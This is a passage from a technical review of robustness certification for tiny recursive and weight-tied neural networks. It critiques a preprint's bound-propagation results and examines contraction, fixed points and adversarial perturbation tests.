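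| Model | Distinct blocks | Parameters | Layer evaluations | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | 42 | 105.6 million | 42 | 93.8% | 2.6% |
| Weight-tied | 2 | 5.03 million | 42 | 94.5% | 32.6% |
| Weight-tied, longer unrolls | 2 | 5.03 million | 672 | 94.9% | 74.7% |

The first two models do the same amount of computation per puzzle, but the feedforward network has 21 times as many parameters. Both solve most of the training puzzles, so weight tying mainly affects how well the solution method generalizes to new puzzles. Intermediate designs with the same number of layer evaluations support this. A network that ran 21 blocks twice solved 3.3% of the test puzzles, and one that ran 6 blocks seven times solved 4.8%.

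Adding layers improved the feedforward networks only slightly. Networks with 4, 16 and 64 layers solved 1.8%, 2.1% and 2.6% of problems, and a 256-layer version ran out of memory. On mazes with a single shortest path, the feedforward networks solved none, while a tiny recursive model solved 44.9%.

Longer unrolls explain only part of the rise from 32.6% to 74.7%. Doubling the number of passes raised accuracy to 51.3%, but using 16 times as many, with a loss only at the end, gave 51.8%. Accuracy reached 74.7% when Huang and colleagues also divided each run into segments and updated the weights after every segment. Adding a hierarchical state and a learned halting score, the remaining components of a tiny recursive model, raised it to 84.8%.

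These networks learned from the puzzles and their solutions, not from a recursive model's outputs. The comparison is strong evidence against training a feedforward network directly on the task, but weaker evidence against distillation, where the new network could learn from the recursive model's intermediate states or from its answers to millions of additional puzzles.

The feedforward and weight-tied networks with 42 layer evaluations must give different answers on at least 30% of the test puzzles. No useful δ can exist for a set that includes those puzzles, so a robustness proof for the feedforward network would guarantee little about the weight-tied one.

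### Deploying the stand-in

All these difficulties disappear if the developer deploys the stand-in itself, because its proof then covers the system in use without a δ. The recursive model may have served as a teacher or a source of training data, but its behaviour no longer matters for the guarantee.

Replacing the recursive block can be a good choice when a feedforward network performs about as well. The feedforward network usually runs in a fixed time, has no solver error, and can be trained with methods such as IBP that tighten its bounds. In the controller example, it was also about 35 times as fast as the solver it replaced. Deploying a fully unrolled model with a fixed K has the same advantage for the proof without changing the function, though the bounds may be too loose to prove much.

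On tasks like Sudoku-Extreme, the feedforward network's lower accuracy also limits what can be proved, because verified accuracy cannot exceed test accuracy. The feedforward Sudoku network has a test accuracy of 2.6%, so even a perfect verifier could not give it a higher verified accuracy.

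## A published case: certifying tiny recursive models with Veriphi

*Veriphi* (Deshmukh, Savin and Arya, 2026) applied bound propagation to a simplified tiny recursive model and reported proofs for up to 78% of the handwritten digits and 94% of the colour photographs tested. The June preprint does not state how many recursion steps the model ran or how the recursive block was passed to the verifier, so the certificates could cover either a recursive model or a feedforward stand-in.

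### Attacks first, bounds second

Veriphi begins each query with two quick attacks. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every pixel by ε in the direction that increases the loss, according to the gradient, and an iterated version repeats the move in smaller steps. If an attack changes the answer, Veriphi reports a counterexample and stops. Otherwise, the library auto_LiRPA computes bounds on the class scores. Veriphi declares the image robust if the lower bound for the true class is above the upper bound for every other class.

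This final comparison is sound, but it ignores how the scores depend on each other. Suppose the true class scores h + 1 and its rival scores h, where h lies between 0 and 2. The true class always leads by 1, but the test fails because the two ranges, 1 to 3 and 0 to 2, overlap. Bounding the difference between the scores would prove that the true class scores higher, so Veriphi may miss some proofs that its relaxation allows.

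On MNIST at ε = 0.1, running the attacks first reduced the average time per image from 1.21 to 0.22 seconds. Deshmukh and colleagues attribute this to the 40% of images that the attacks falsified. But if the other 60% still took 1.21 seconds each, the average would be 0.81 seconds, with 0.08 for the attacks and 0.73 for the bounds. Most of the speed-up must come from something else, such as the surviving images being much quicker to verify than average.

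### The model and its training

The model keeps an answer state y and a latent state z, each with 256 numbers. It updates the latent state H times, z ← f_z(x, y, z), then the answer once, y ← f_y(y, z), and repeats this cycle L times. A linear layer computes the class scores from the final y. The original tiny recursive model uses one network for both updates, while this variant uses two. Both are built from linear layers and ReLUs, without attention, so a verifier needs only the usual pairs of bounding lines. The equations contain no halting score, so every input goes through the same number of passes.

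Deshmukh and colleagues trained tiny recursive models on images instead of puzzles, using three methods. The MNIST version has 191,000 parameters. The baseline used the ordinary classification loss. PGD training fitted the network to the worst images that a PGD attack could find, at ε = 2/255 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. IBP training added a loss computed from interval bounds, at ε = 1/255 and 2/255.

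They then drew 512 random test images for each setting and computed bounds with β-CROWN. These are the verified percentages for MNIST:

| Training | ε = 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| IBP | 18 | 47 | 77 | 78 | 75 |
| PGD | 30 | 43 | 63 | 65 | 60 |

The CIFAR-10 experiments used radii about ten times smaller:

| Training | ε = 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.008 |
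|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 82 | 55 | 13 | 1 | 0 |
| IBP | 78 | 51 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| PGD | 94 | 90 | 80 | 67 | 58 |

Deshmukh and colleagues conclude that the best training method depends on the dataset, with IBP ahead on simple images and PGD on complex ones.

They also compared three bounding methods on the PGD-trained MNIST model at ε = 0.08. CROWN verified 62% of the images in 0.18 seconds each, α-CROWN 65% in 0.22 seconds, and β-CROWN 65% in 0.24 seconds. β-CROWN improves on α-CROWN only through its multipliers for split conditions, so the two produce the same bounds when there are no splits. One would therefore expect equal percentages from a run without branching, and Deshmukh and colleagues describe no splitting rule. The limit of 60 seconds per image left plenty of time to branch.

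The paper concludes from this that plain CROWN is the best practical compromise. That may be true for this network, but it is weak advice for deeper graphs, because PROVER's optimised planes helped most on the LSTMs with the most layers.

### Was the loop unrolled?

The main text defines H and L but does not give their values. The best evidence for them is in the model cards, the short descriptions that accompany the trained networks online. The usage example in Hugging Face's *TRM MNIST IBP (ε=0.15)* sets both loop counts to 2, as do the other MNIST cards and the CIFAR-10 card. If these counts correspond to H and L, the model updates its latent state four times and its answer twice, making six network calls, compared with 21 in a single supervision step of the original.

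Unrolling is the most likely explanation, because a loop with a fixed number of iterations is easy to unroll and auto_LiRPA would normally do it automatically. In the library's quick-start guide, the user wraps an ordinary PyTorch model together with a sample input. The library builds its graph by running the model on that input, so a loop that runs twice becomes two copies of the loop body.

The evidence is inconclusive, though. The example code on the cards loads a model and, at most, runs it on an input; it contains no verification step. Deshmukh and colleagues also describe Veriphi's task as "single-pass classification" to contrast Veriphi with BEAVER, a verifier for language models that generate text one token at a time. The phrase could suggest a network without recursion, but given that contrast, it may mean only that the classifier gives its whole answer at once.

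The cards may not describe the networks in the tables. They list states of 512 numbers, hidden layers of 1,024 and 105.8 million parameters, while the preprint reports 256-number states and 191,000 parameters. Neither total fits the cards' dimensions, which give about 4 million parameters if each update network has one hidden layer. The MNIST runs can't have used 105.8 million parameters, which would fill 106 megabytes even at one byte each, because their peak GPU memory was between 18 and 53 megabytes. The 105.8 million figure matches the size of a separate logistics model and may have been copied from there.

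If the verifier was run on the unrolled model, each proof covers the recursive model at the loop counts used for verification, and a third cycle would need a new proof. If it was run on a feedforward replacement, each proof covers only that network, because Deshmukh and colleagues do not publish the margins and score differences needed to extend it to the recursive model.

Under either reading, the percentages are little evidence about recursion itself, because Deshmukh and colleagues didn't vary the number of steps or train a feedforward network of similar size for comparison. Six calls to small ReLU networks also make a fairly shallow graph, so success there is little evidence about the much deeper original.

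### Proofs that become more common at larger radii

On MNIST, the IBP row rises from 18% at ε = 0.01 to 78% at ε = 0.08. A fixed network's robustness can't increase with the radius, because the images within 0.08 of a digit include all those within 0.01. If 78% of the digits are provably robust at 0.08, at least 78% must be provably robust at 0.01.

Deshmukh and colleagues may have drawn a new sample of images at each radius, but sampling error is far too small to explain a rise of 60 percentage points. With 512 images, the standard error is about 2 points for each figure and 2.5 for the difference between them.

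The verifier's choice of lines could explain a small part of the loss. CROWN uses a simple rule to pick the lower line for each unstable ReLU, and changing ε can change the slope it picks. An image might then pass at 0.08 and fail at 0.01, even though the lines that worked at 0.08 would still be valid. However, the intervals and the gaps between each ReLU and its bounding lines generally shrink as ε shrinks. The table also uses β-CROWN, which searches for good slopes, so this cause is very unlikely to produce a loss of 60 points.

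The PGD row has the same problem, rising from 30% to 65%, while every CIFAR-10 row falls as it should. This could happen if different columns come from different networks. Each model card describes a single trained network, so the cards allow a partial check. The three other MNIST cards with results for trained defences are Hugging Face's *TRM MNIST IBP (ε=0.01)*, *TRM MNIST PGD (ε=0.15)* and *TRM MNIST PGD (ε=0.20)*. The next table compares their verified percentages with those in the preprint.

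| Network | ε = 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP, preprint | 18 | 77 | 78 | 75 |
| IBP, card for training at 0.15 | not given | 61 | 78 | 75 |
| IBP, card for training at 0.01 | 68 | 61 | 75 | not given |
| PGD, preprint | 30 | 63 | 65 | 60 |
| PGD, card for training at 0.15 | not given | 48 | 63 | 63 |
| PGD, card for training at 0.20 | not given | 45 | 60 | 58 |

One card gives 68% at ε = 0.01, so the preprint's 18% looks more like a mix-up than a property of IBP training. But on all four cards the percentage rises by 14 to 17 points between 0.06 and 0.08, about five times the standard error of the difference. Mixing up networks between columns can't explain a rise within one network. The remaining possible explanations include inconsistent pixel scaling and mistakes in the verification runs or the records.

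The training radii also differ between the preprint and the cards. According to the preprint, the IBP model was trained at a radius of 1/255, or about 0.004, yet was proved robust for most images at a radius twenty times as large. One card lists a training radius of 0.15, which would make that result much less surprising. The PGD cards list seven attack steps of 0.01 each, so an attack that starts from the original image can change a pixel by at most 0.07. If training used no random starting points, its attacks never reached the stated radii of 0.15 and 0.20, and the comparison with IBP was uneven.

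Anyone with the released weights could test the anomaly by verifying the same 512 digits at 0.01 and 0.08. Until someone does, the MNIST percentages are poor evidence for either training method.

### The missing clean accuracy

The CIFAR-10 percentages fall as ε increases, but they seem high. Verified accuracy counts only images that the network classifies correctly, so 94% at ε = 0.001 would require at least 94% accuracy on unperturbed images, which would be remarkable for a small network without convolutions. The equilibrium models that Müller and colleagues verified classified 55 and 63 of 100 CIFAR-10 images correctly. PGD training at 8/255 also tends to lower accuracy on unperturbed images.

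Deshmukh and colleagues report no clean accuracy for any model. Their percentages probably either cover only correctly classified images or count all predictions that provably stay the same, whether right or wrong. If a network classified half the images correctly and the verifier proved 94% of those robust, the verified accuracy would be 47%.

This also affects the ranking of the training methods. Training can make a network's predictions very stable but less accurate, and in the extreme case a network that always gives the same answer is perfectly robust. Without the clean accuracies, we can't tell how much of PGD's lead on CIFAR-10 comes from trading accuracy for stability.

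That model's Hugging Face card, *TRM CIFAR-10 PGD*, repeats the five percentages but lists 50 training epochs and seven attack steps, while the preprint lists 100 epochs and typically 20 steps. The card gives no clean accuracy either.

### Input size, depth and the error formula

Deshmukh and colleagues explain the failure of IBP training on CIFAR-10 by the larger input, which has 3,072 coordinates compared with 784 on MNIST. They write that the error of interval bounds grows "quadratically with network depth and input dimension", but their formula has a different form:

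bound width ∝ d · ε · ‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖ · … · ‖W_L‖,

where d is the input dimension and L here is the number of layers. The width is proportional to d, not to its square. Nor is it quadratic in depth, because each additional layer multiplies it by another norm.

A weight-tied model applies the same weights at every pass, so K passes contribute a factor of ‖W‖ᴷ to the bound width. With a norm of 1.4, going from 4 passes to 42 widens the bounds about 357,000 times, while quadratic growth would widen them 110 times. With a norm of 0.9, the same change would shrink the factor to 0.018 times its earlier value. The formula also omits the question x, which enters every latent update and adds to the width each time. Depth may therefore matter far more than input size for a recursive model, but the experiments either held depth fixed or didn't report changing it.

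Even if the formula is correct, it doesn't explain the result. The CIFAR-10 inputs have about four times as many coordinates, but the radii are ten times smaller. At the largest CIFAR-10 radius, d · ε is 3,072 × 0.008 = 24.6. On MNIST at ε = 0.08, where IBP training supposedly did best, it is 784 × 0.08 = 62.7. With similar weights, the CIFAR-10 bounds should have been narrower.

Failed training is a better explanation. The IBP-trained network stays within four points of the baseline at every radius and has no proofs at 0.008, almost exactly its training radius. Gowal (2019), in *Scalable Verified Training for Provably Robust Image Classification*, warns that using interval bounds naively makes optimisation difficult and performance unstable, and introduces a training curriculum to avoid this. The CIFAR-10 comparison also favoured PGD, which trained at a radius four times as large. Deshmukh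 and colleagues acknowledge that the two datasets differ in visual complexity as well as size, and propose experiments that vary one at a time.

### The logistics model

The largest network in the study has 105,847,690 parameters and plans the handling of jigs, the frames that hold aircraft parts during transport on Airbus's Beluga cargo planes. It takes an input with 23,840 coordinates and scores 10 possible actions for each of 821 jigs, for a total of 8,210 outputs. Deshmukh and colleagues sampled 10 of their 2,336 problems and set ε = 0.05. Veriphi verified four and found counterexamples for the other six, taking an average of 2.6 seconds per problem.

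With four successes in ten trials, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 12% to 74%. It is also unclear what Veriphi proved. Deshmukh and colleagues conclude that the verified plans still satisfy the logistics constraints when flight delays or demand change by up to 5%, but the only property they define compares the true class with the other classes, which doesn't directly apply to a plan with 821 decisions.

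A proof that the plan stays the same wouldn't establish that it still satisfies the constraints. Suppose a plan puts 98 tonnes on a flight with a capacity of 100, and the perturbation lowers the capacity to 95. A perfectly robust model returns the same plan, which now overloads the plane. To prove that the constraints hold, the specification would have to include them, with the perturbed capacities as variables.

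The reported peak memory of 380 megabytes raises another doubt, because the weights alone take 423 megabytes at 32 bits each. Vorobyov and Ilyushin note that standard implementations of CROWN keep all the weights and relaxation coefficients on one GPU. A table of coefficients linking all 8,210 outputs to all 23,840 inputs would take another 783 megabytes, although a program can process it in batches. The run may have kept part of the model off the GPU or used 16-bit weights, which would make rounding a larger concern for soundness. Either way, the experiment isn't yet convincing evidence that bound propagation scales to recursive models of this size.

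### Recursive controllers without certificates

A tiny recursive model for control shows how much a fuller proof would have to cover. *Tiny Recursive Control* (Jain and Linares, 2025) trains a network of about 1.5 million parameters to plan a sequence of control actions, such as the thrust of a spacecraft landing on Mars. The network proposes a first plan, simulates the trajectory, measures how far it ends from the target and uses that error to correct the plan. It repeats the correction three times with the same weights, calling its shared reasoning module 15 to 21 times in all.

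On a standard nonlinear oscillator, its plans had an average objective value of 79.6, equal to the optimum. In the landing task, three rounds of correction reduced average fuel use from about 300 to 130 kilograms. But Jain and Linares state that the method provides no provable stability certificates, which they leave to future work using either verification methods or training based on Lyapunov functions, quantities that must decrease along every trajectory of a stable system.

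Some of the measurements suggest stability. The trajectory error fell at every round in most test cases, and plots show latent states from different starting points gathering in a small region after three rounds. A contraction would produce such plots, but a finite sample can't establish a contraction factor for every state, and a Lyapunov argument has to cover every trajectory.

The graph would also be harder to bound than Veriphi's, because the reasoning module uses self-attention and every round includes a simulation. For the oscillator, each simulation has 100 time steps, so the unrolled graph contains 300 steps of nonlinear motion as well as the calls to the network. Each correction ends by clipping the controls to their permitted range, so no verifier is needed to guarantee that the oscillator's controls stay between −2 and 2 on every input. This doesn't ensure that the system reaches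 its target.

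## Perturbation tests: does real sensitivity grow with the number of steps?

Even without a certificate, researchers can test a recursive model by changing its input slightly and measuring the effect on the output. These perturbation tests can help show whether the model itself becomes more sensitive with each pass through the block or whether only the verifier's bounds widen.

### What an attack can settle

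If an attack changes the answer, the network is not robust at that perturbation size, but a failed attack does not prove that it is robust. Random noise is an even weaker test because it measures only typical sensitivity.

A certificate gives a lower limit on the true radius, the largest ε at which the answer can't change, and an attack gives an upper limit. For the plain 14-step network that Ko and colleagues tested, the two limits differed by a factor of 35 on average. Narrowing such a gap requires tighter bounds or a stronger attack.

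### The same model at 4, 8 and 12 passes

*Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword* (Trinh, Akhtar and Azam, 2026) directly tested whether sensitivity grows with the number of passes in vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. One such model, RD-VLA, applies the same recurrent module to its latent state 12 times before it chooses an action. The comparison models were OpenVLA-OFT, which acts without a reasoning step, and DeepThinkVLA, which first writes a plan in text. All three performed simulated manipulation tasks, such as putting a bottle in a basket.

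The main attack was PGD with ten gradient steps, changing each pixel by at most 8/255. Trinh and colleagues defined amplification as

ρ = ‖a′ − a‖/ε,

where a is the action on clean images, a vector of seven numbers, and a′ is the action under attack. They averaged the difference over the steps of each episode. Since ε limits each pixel separately and isn't the length of the whole image change, the absolute size of ρ means little. The comparison between step counts is what matters.

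They ran the trained model with 4, 8 and 12 passes, without retraining it. Each row of the table covers 12 combinations of task suite and random seed, with 50 episodes per combination.

| Passes | Success, clean | Success, attacked | ρ (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 72.8% | 0% | 48.68 (0.62) |
| 8 | 88.0% | 0% | 48.70 (0.41) |
| 12 | 89.2% | 0% | 48.96 (0.30) |

Amplification rose by a factor of 1.005 from 8 to 12 passes, a change well within the standard errors. If every pass multiplied the perturbation, the factor should have been about 2.0.

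That prediction came from a separate experiment with random noise of standard deviation 0.2, in which amplification was 4.61 for RD-VLA and 0.56 for OpenVLA-OFT. Trinh and colleagues attributed the whole ratio, 8.22, to the 12 passes. This gives a factor of 1.192 per pass (1.192¹² ≈ 8.2), so four more passes should multiply the perturbation by 1.192⁴ ≈ 2.0. But the two models also differ in their action heads and in size (0.5 billion and about 7 billion parameters), so 1.192 was only a rough guess at the effect of one pass.

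Trinh and colleagues conclude that the amplification is a fixed property of the architecture. They attribute it to the vision encoder and to the fixed point the recurrence converges to, not to a build-up over passes.

### A measurement at its ceiling

Another of their results suggests a less interesting explanation, that the action change had reached a ceiling. The attack changed the average action by 1.510 at ε = 4/255 and by 1.536 at 8/255, so doubling the perturbation barely increased the change. Dividing by ε therefore gives an amplification of about 96 at the smaller size and 49 at the larger.

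A limit on how far the action can move can hide growth in sensitivity. Suppose the true amplification were 100 after 4 passes, 200 after 8 and 400 after 12, but the action could never move by more than 1.5. At ε = 8/255, all three runs would hit that limit, and ρ would be 48 each time. Trinh and colleagues interpret the ceiling as a sign that the attack pushes the recurrence into an attractor (a set of states that draws in nearby ones) whose output barely depends on ε. They may be right, but ρ would then measure how far apart two end states are rather than how fast a small deviation grows.

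The measurement also seems to compare whole episodes. Once the attacked robot moves differently, its camera records a different scene, so later differences between actions don't come from the perturbation alone. Over an episode of at most 300 steps, the differences in the arm's position added up to about 74 metres. Comparing actions on the same images would avoid this problem.

Smaller perturbations would make a better test. RD-VLA's success rate fell gradually under random noise, from 73.8% at a standard deviation of 0.05 to 54.2% at 0.1 and 14.8% at 0.2. An effect of the step count could have been visible at the lower noise levels, but Trinh and colleagues varied the step count only under the attack at 8/255. They also tested only one model with a recurrent module, and only in simulation. The experiment contradicts the predicted doubling, but it is weak evidence that small perturbations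 don't grow.

### How a bound can grow while sensitivity stays flat

A flat curve is still what one would expect from a contraction. Take the block z ← 0.5z + x, starting at z = 0. If x changes by δ, the state after K passes changes by

(1 + 0.5 + … + 0.5^{K−1})δ = 2(1 − 0.5ᴷ)δ,

which is 1.875δ after 4 passes, 1.992δ after 8 and 1.9995δ after 12. Every pass adds the perturbation again, but it also halves what the earlier passes left behind. The ratio between 12 and 8 passes is 1.004.

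Suppose a verifier can prove only that one pass multiplies a deviation by at most 1.2. Its bounds are then 5.4δ, 16.5δ and 39.6δ. All three are sound, but the last is more than seven times the first, although the real sensitivity has hardly changed.

The verifier's factor may be too large because its relaxation is loose. Or the factor may be correct, but only for states that the model leaves quickly or never visits, as with the tanh neuron that doubles small deviations only near 0. In the second case, a verifier can tighten its bounds by using smaller sets of states around the attractor.

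The loosest bounds come from multiplying the norms of all the layers. Trinh and colleagues obtained a bound of 855.8 this way for the action head of OpenVLA-OFT alone, while the measured amplification of the entire model under random noise was 0.56. Looseness explains only part of that gap, because the product bounds worst-case amplification, which random noise doesn't measure. Strong noise lowered this model's success rate from 96.5% to 89.0%, but the PGD attack lowered it to 18.2%.

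### Do trained recursive models contract?

If a trained block were a contraction with a known factor, a verifier could compute bounds for any number of passes. However, most of the evidence concerns either the residual (how far the next pass would move the state) or where individual runs end.

Huang and colleagues found that more passes through their Equilibrium Reasoners usually brought smaller residuals and more correct answers. They call this convergence to an attractor, which is a weaker condition than reaching a fixed point because the state may also settle into a stable region or a small repeating cycle. In one of their training runs, the residual dropped sharply up to the eighth iteration and then changed little.

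They also started the model from 512 random states on each Sudoku in a set. Some puzzles had both a correct attractor and wrong ones with equally low residuals. A contraction has exactly one fixed point, so the block can't be a contraction over its whole state space on those puzzles. The error formulas in their appendix assume a contraction factor below one near the attractor, but they did not measure that factor.

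*Fixed-Point Reasoners* (Movahedi, Milovanović and colleagues, 2026) presents a tiny recursive model that stops when its state barely changes between passes. It solved 94.2% of the Sudoku-Extreme test puzzles. Each pass runs the state through a stack of transformer layers, multiplies the result by a learned scale α and adds the input again. If the stack stretches distances by at most λ, a pass is a contraction whenever αλ < 1. The paper proves this but states that nothing guarantees the condition in practice. On some inputs, the state kept circling in a small region without converging.

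Their remedy is damping, which solvers for equilibrium models also use. They prove convergence for small enough steps if every eigenvalue of the block's derivative at the fixed point has a real part below one. The proof covers only starting states close to that point.

The stopping rule is loose for a proof. In the comparisons of computing effort, a run counted as finished once the residual was below 10% of the size of the state. With a contraction factor of 0.9, the distance from the state to the fixed point could then be as large as the state itself. Daulbaev, Glazkov and colleagues (2026) make the related objection in *Reasoning on the Simplex* that a small residual in an unconstrained latent space doesn't show that the state is a fixed point.

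*Spherical Fixed-Point Reasoners* (2026), an October preprint, reports the most direct check. It describes running a maze-solving model from eight starting states, for 1,000 undamped passes each, at different values of a setting that controls how strongly the input enters each pass. All eight runs reached the same fixed point only when the setting was between about 0.6 and 0.8. The trained value was 0.575, just outside that range. Like an attack, this test can disprove the claim that the model has a single fixed point but can't prove it, because a ninth start might end somewhere else.

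On one maze, the undamped model at its trained setting didn't converge within 1,000 passes, yet it gave the correct path throughout. We could conclude little about such a run from a proof about the fixed point. An inductive invariant could still cover the run if every state in the invariant gives the right answer.

Recurrent language models behave similarly. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that many of them approach a cyclic fixed point, in which each layer of the loop returns to its own state on every pass. In *Solve the Loop* (2026), which trains the loop as a fixed-point problem, the states from iterations 8 to 16 gather at a single attractor. These observations make contraction near typical states plausible but don't establish a contraction factor that a certificate could use.

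### Contraction as a design choice

Behzadian, Daley and colleagues, in *Unrolled Policy Iteration for Tiny Recursive Models*, assume that the latent update has a Lipschitz constant L below one. They don't claim that tiny recursive models meet or need this condition. Under this assumption, the geometric sum used for truncated loops bounds the distance to the fixed point. With L = 0.9, the bound is 77% lower after 16 passes than after 2.

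The experiments enforced the assumption by capping the norms of the layers that update the latent state, with L = 0.9. The models trained on easy 4×4 Sudokus with 2 passes and then ran with 16. With the cap, the extra passes changed the policy (the model's probabilities for its next edit) about 33 times less than without it. The success rate was 90.7% with the cap and 93.3% without, a difference within the variation between the three training runs.

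Part of the stability came from keeping the state inside a ball of radius 10, which both versions did. This alone reduced the drift in the model's value estimates by a factor of 6 to 10. The experiment measured the effect of extra passes, not of a perturbed input. It also doesn't show that a capped model can solve hard puzzles, since the method solved only 4% of full-size Sudokus.

Daulbaev and colleagues build in a weaker guarantee. Their model's state is the answer itself, stored as a probability distribution for every cell. In one version, the update is continuous and always produces a state of this kind, so a fixed point exists whatever the weights are. There may be more than one fixed point, and the iteration may not reach any of them. Their models, with about 7 million parameters, reached 95.1% on Sudoku-Extreme, so at least this limited structure need not reduce accuracy.

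### Weak attacks on equilibrium models

A low measured sensitivity may also mean that the attack was poor. PGD needs the gradient of the output with respect to the input. For a model with a fixed number of passes, an attacker can compute it exactly, as Trinh and colleagues did through all 12 passes of RD-VLA. For an equilibrium model, the derivative of the fixed point is

∂z\*/∂x = (I − J)⁻¹ ∂f/∂x,

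where J is the derivative of the block f with respect to its state. Computing this inverse is expensive in a large model, so attackers often approximate it, for instance by differentiating only the last few passes.

Suppose an input x enters both ReLUs of the two-dimensional block with fixed point (10, 10). Each coordinate of x can change by up to 0.1, and the attacker wants to push p more than 0.1 above 10. The exact gradient of p is (0.52, −1.21), so the attacker raises x₁ and lowers x₂. This raises p by 0.17, and the attack succeeds.

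Differentiating only the last pass gives the gradient (1, 0), so the attacker changes x₁ alone, p moves by 0.05, and the model looks robust. Differentiating through more passes doesn't always help. The last six passes give the gradient (−0.62, −1.69), which has the wrong sign for x₁, and the resulting attack moves p by only 0.07.

In *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Equilibrium Models* (2023), Yang, Pang and Liu estimated gradients at different intermediate states of the solver and used each estimate in a ten-step PGD attack. In one model, the strongest attack on the third state used the gradient from the first. The third state's own gradient gave a weak attack, which they attribute to a mismatch between the estimated gradient and the state. Testing the third state with only its own gradient would have overstated the model's robustness.

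In Craft's results on equilibrium models, too, the images that withstood PGD but were not proved robust may be robust ones that the verifier couldn't certify or fragile ones that the attack missed.

The choice of attack can reverse a conclusion for other recursive models too. Trinh and colleagues also attacked RD-VLA at 4/255, using images generated by a one-step FGSM attack on DeepThinkVLA. RD-VLA's success rate was 87.7%, almost the same as on clean images. RD-VLA failed every task when they used its own gradients and ten steps at the same perturbation size.
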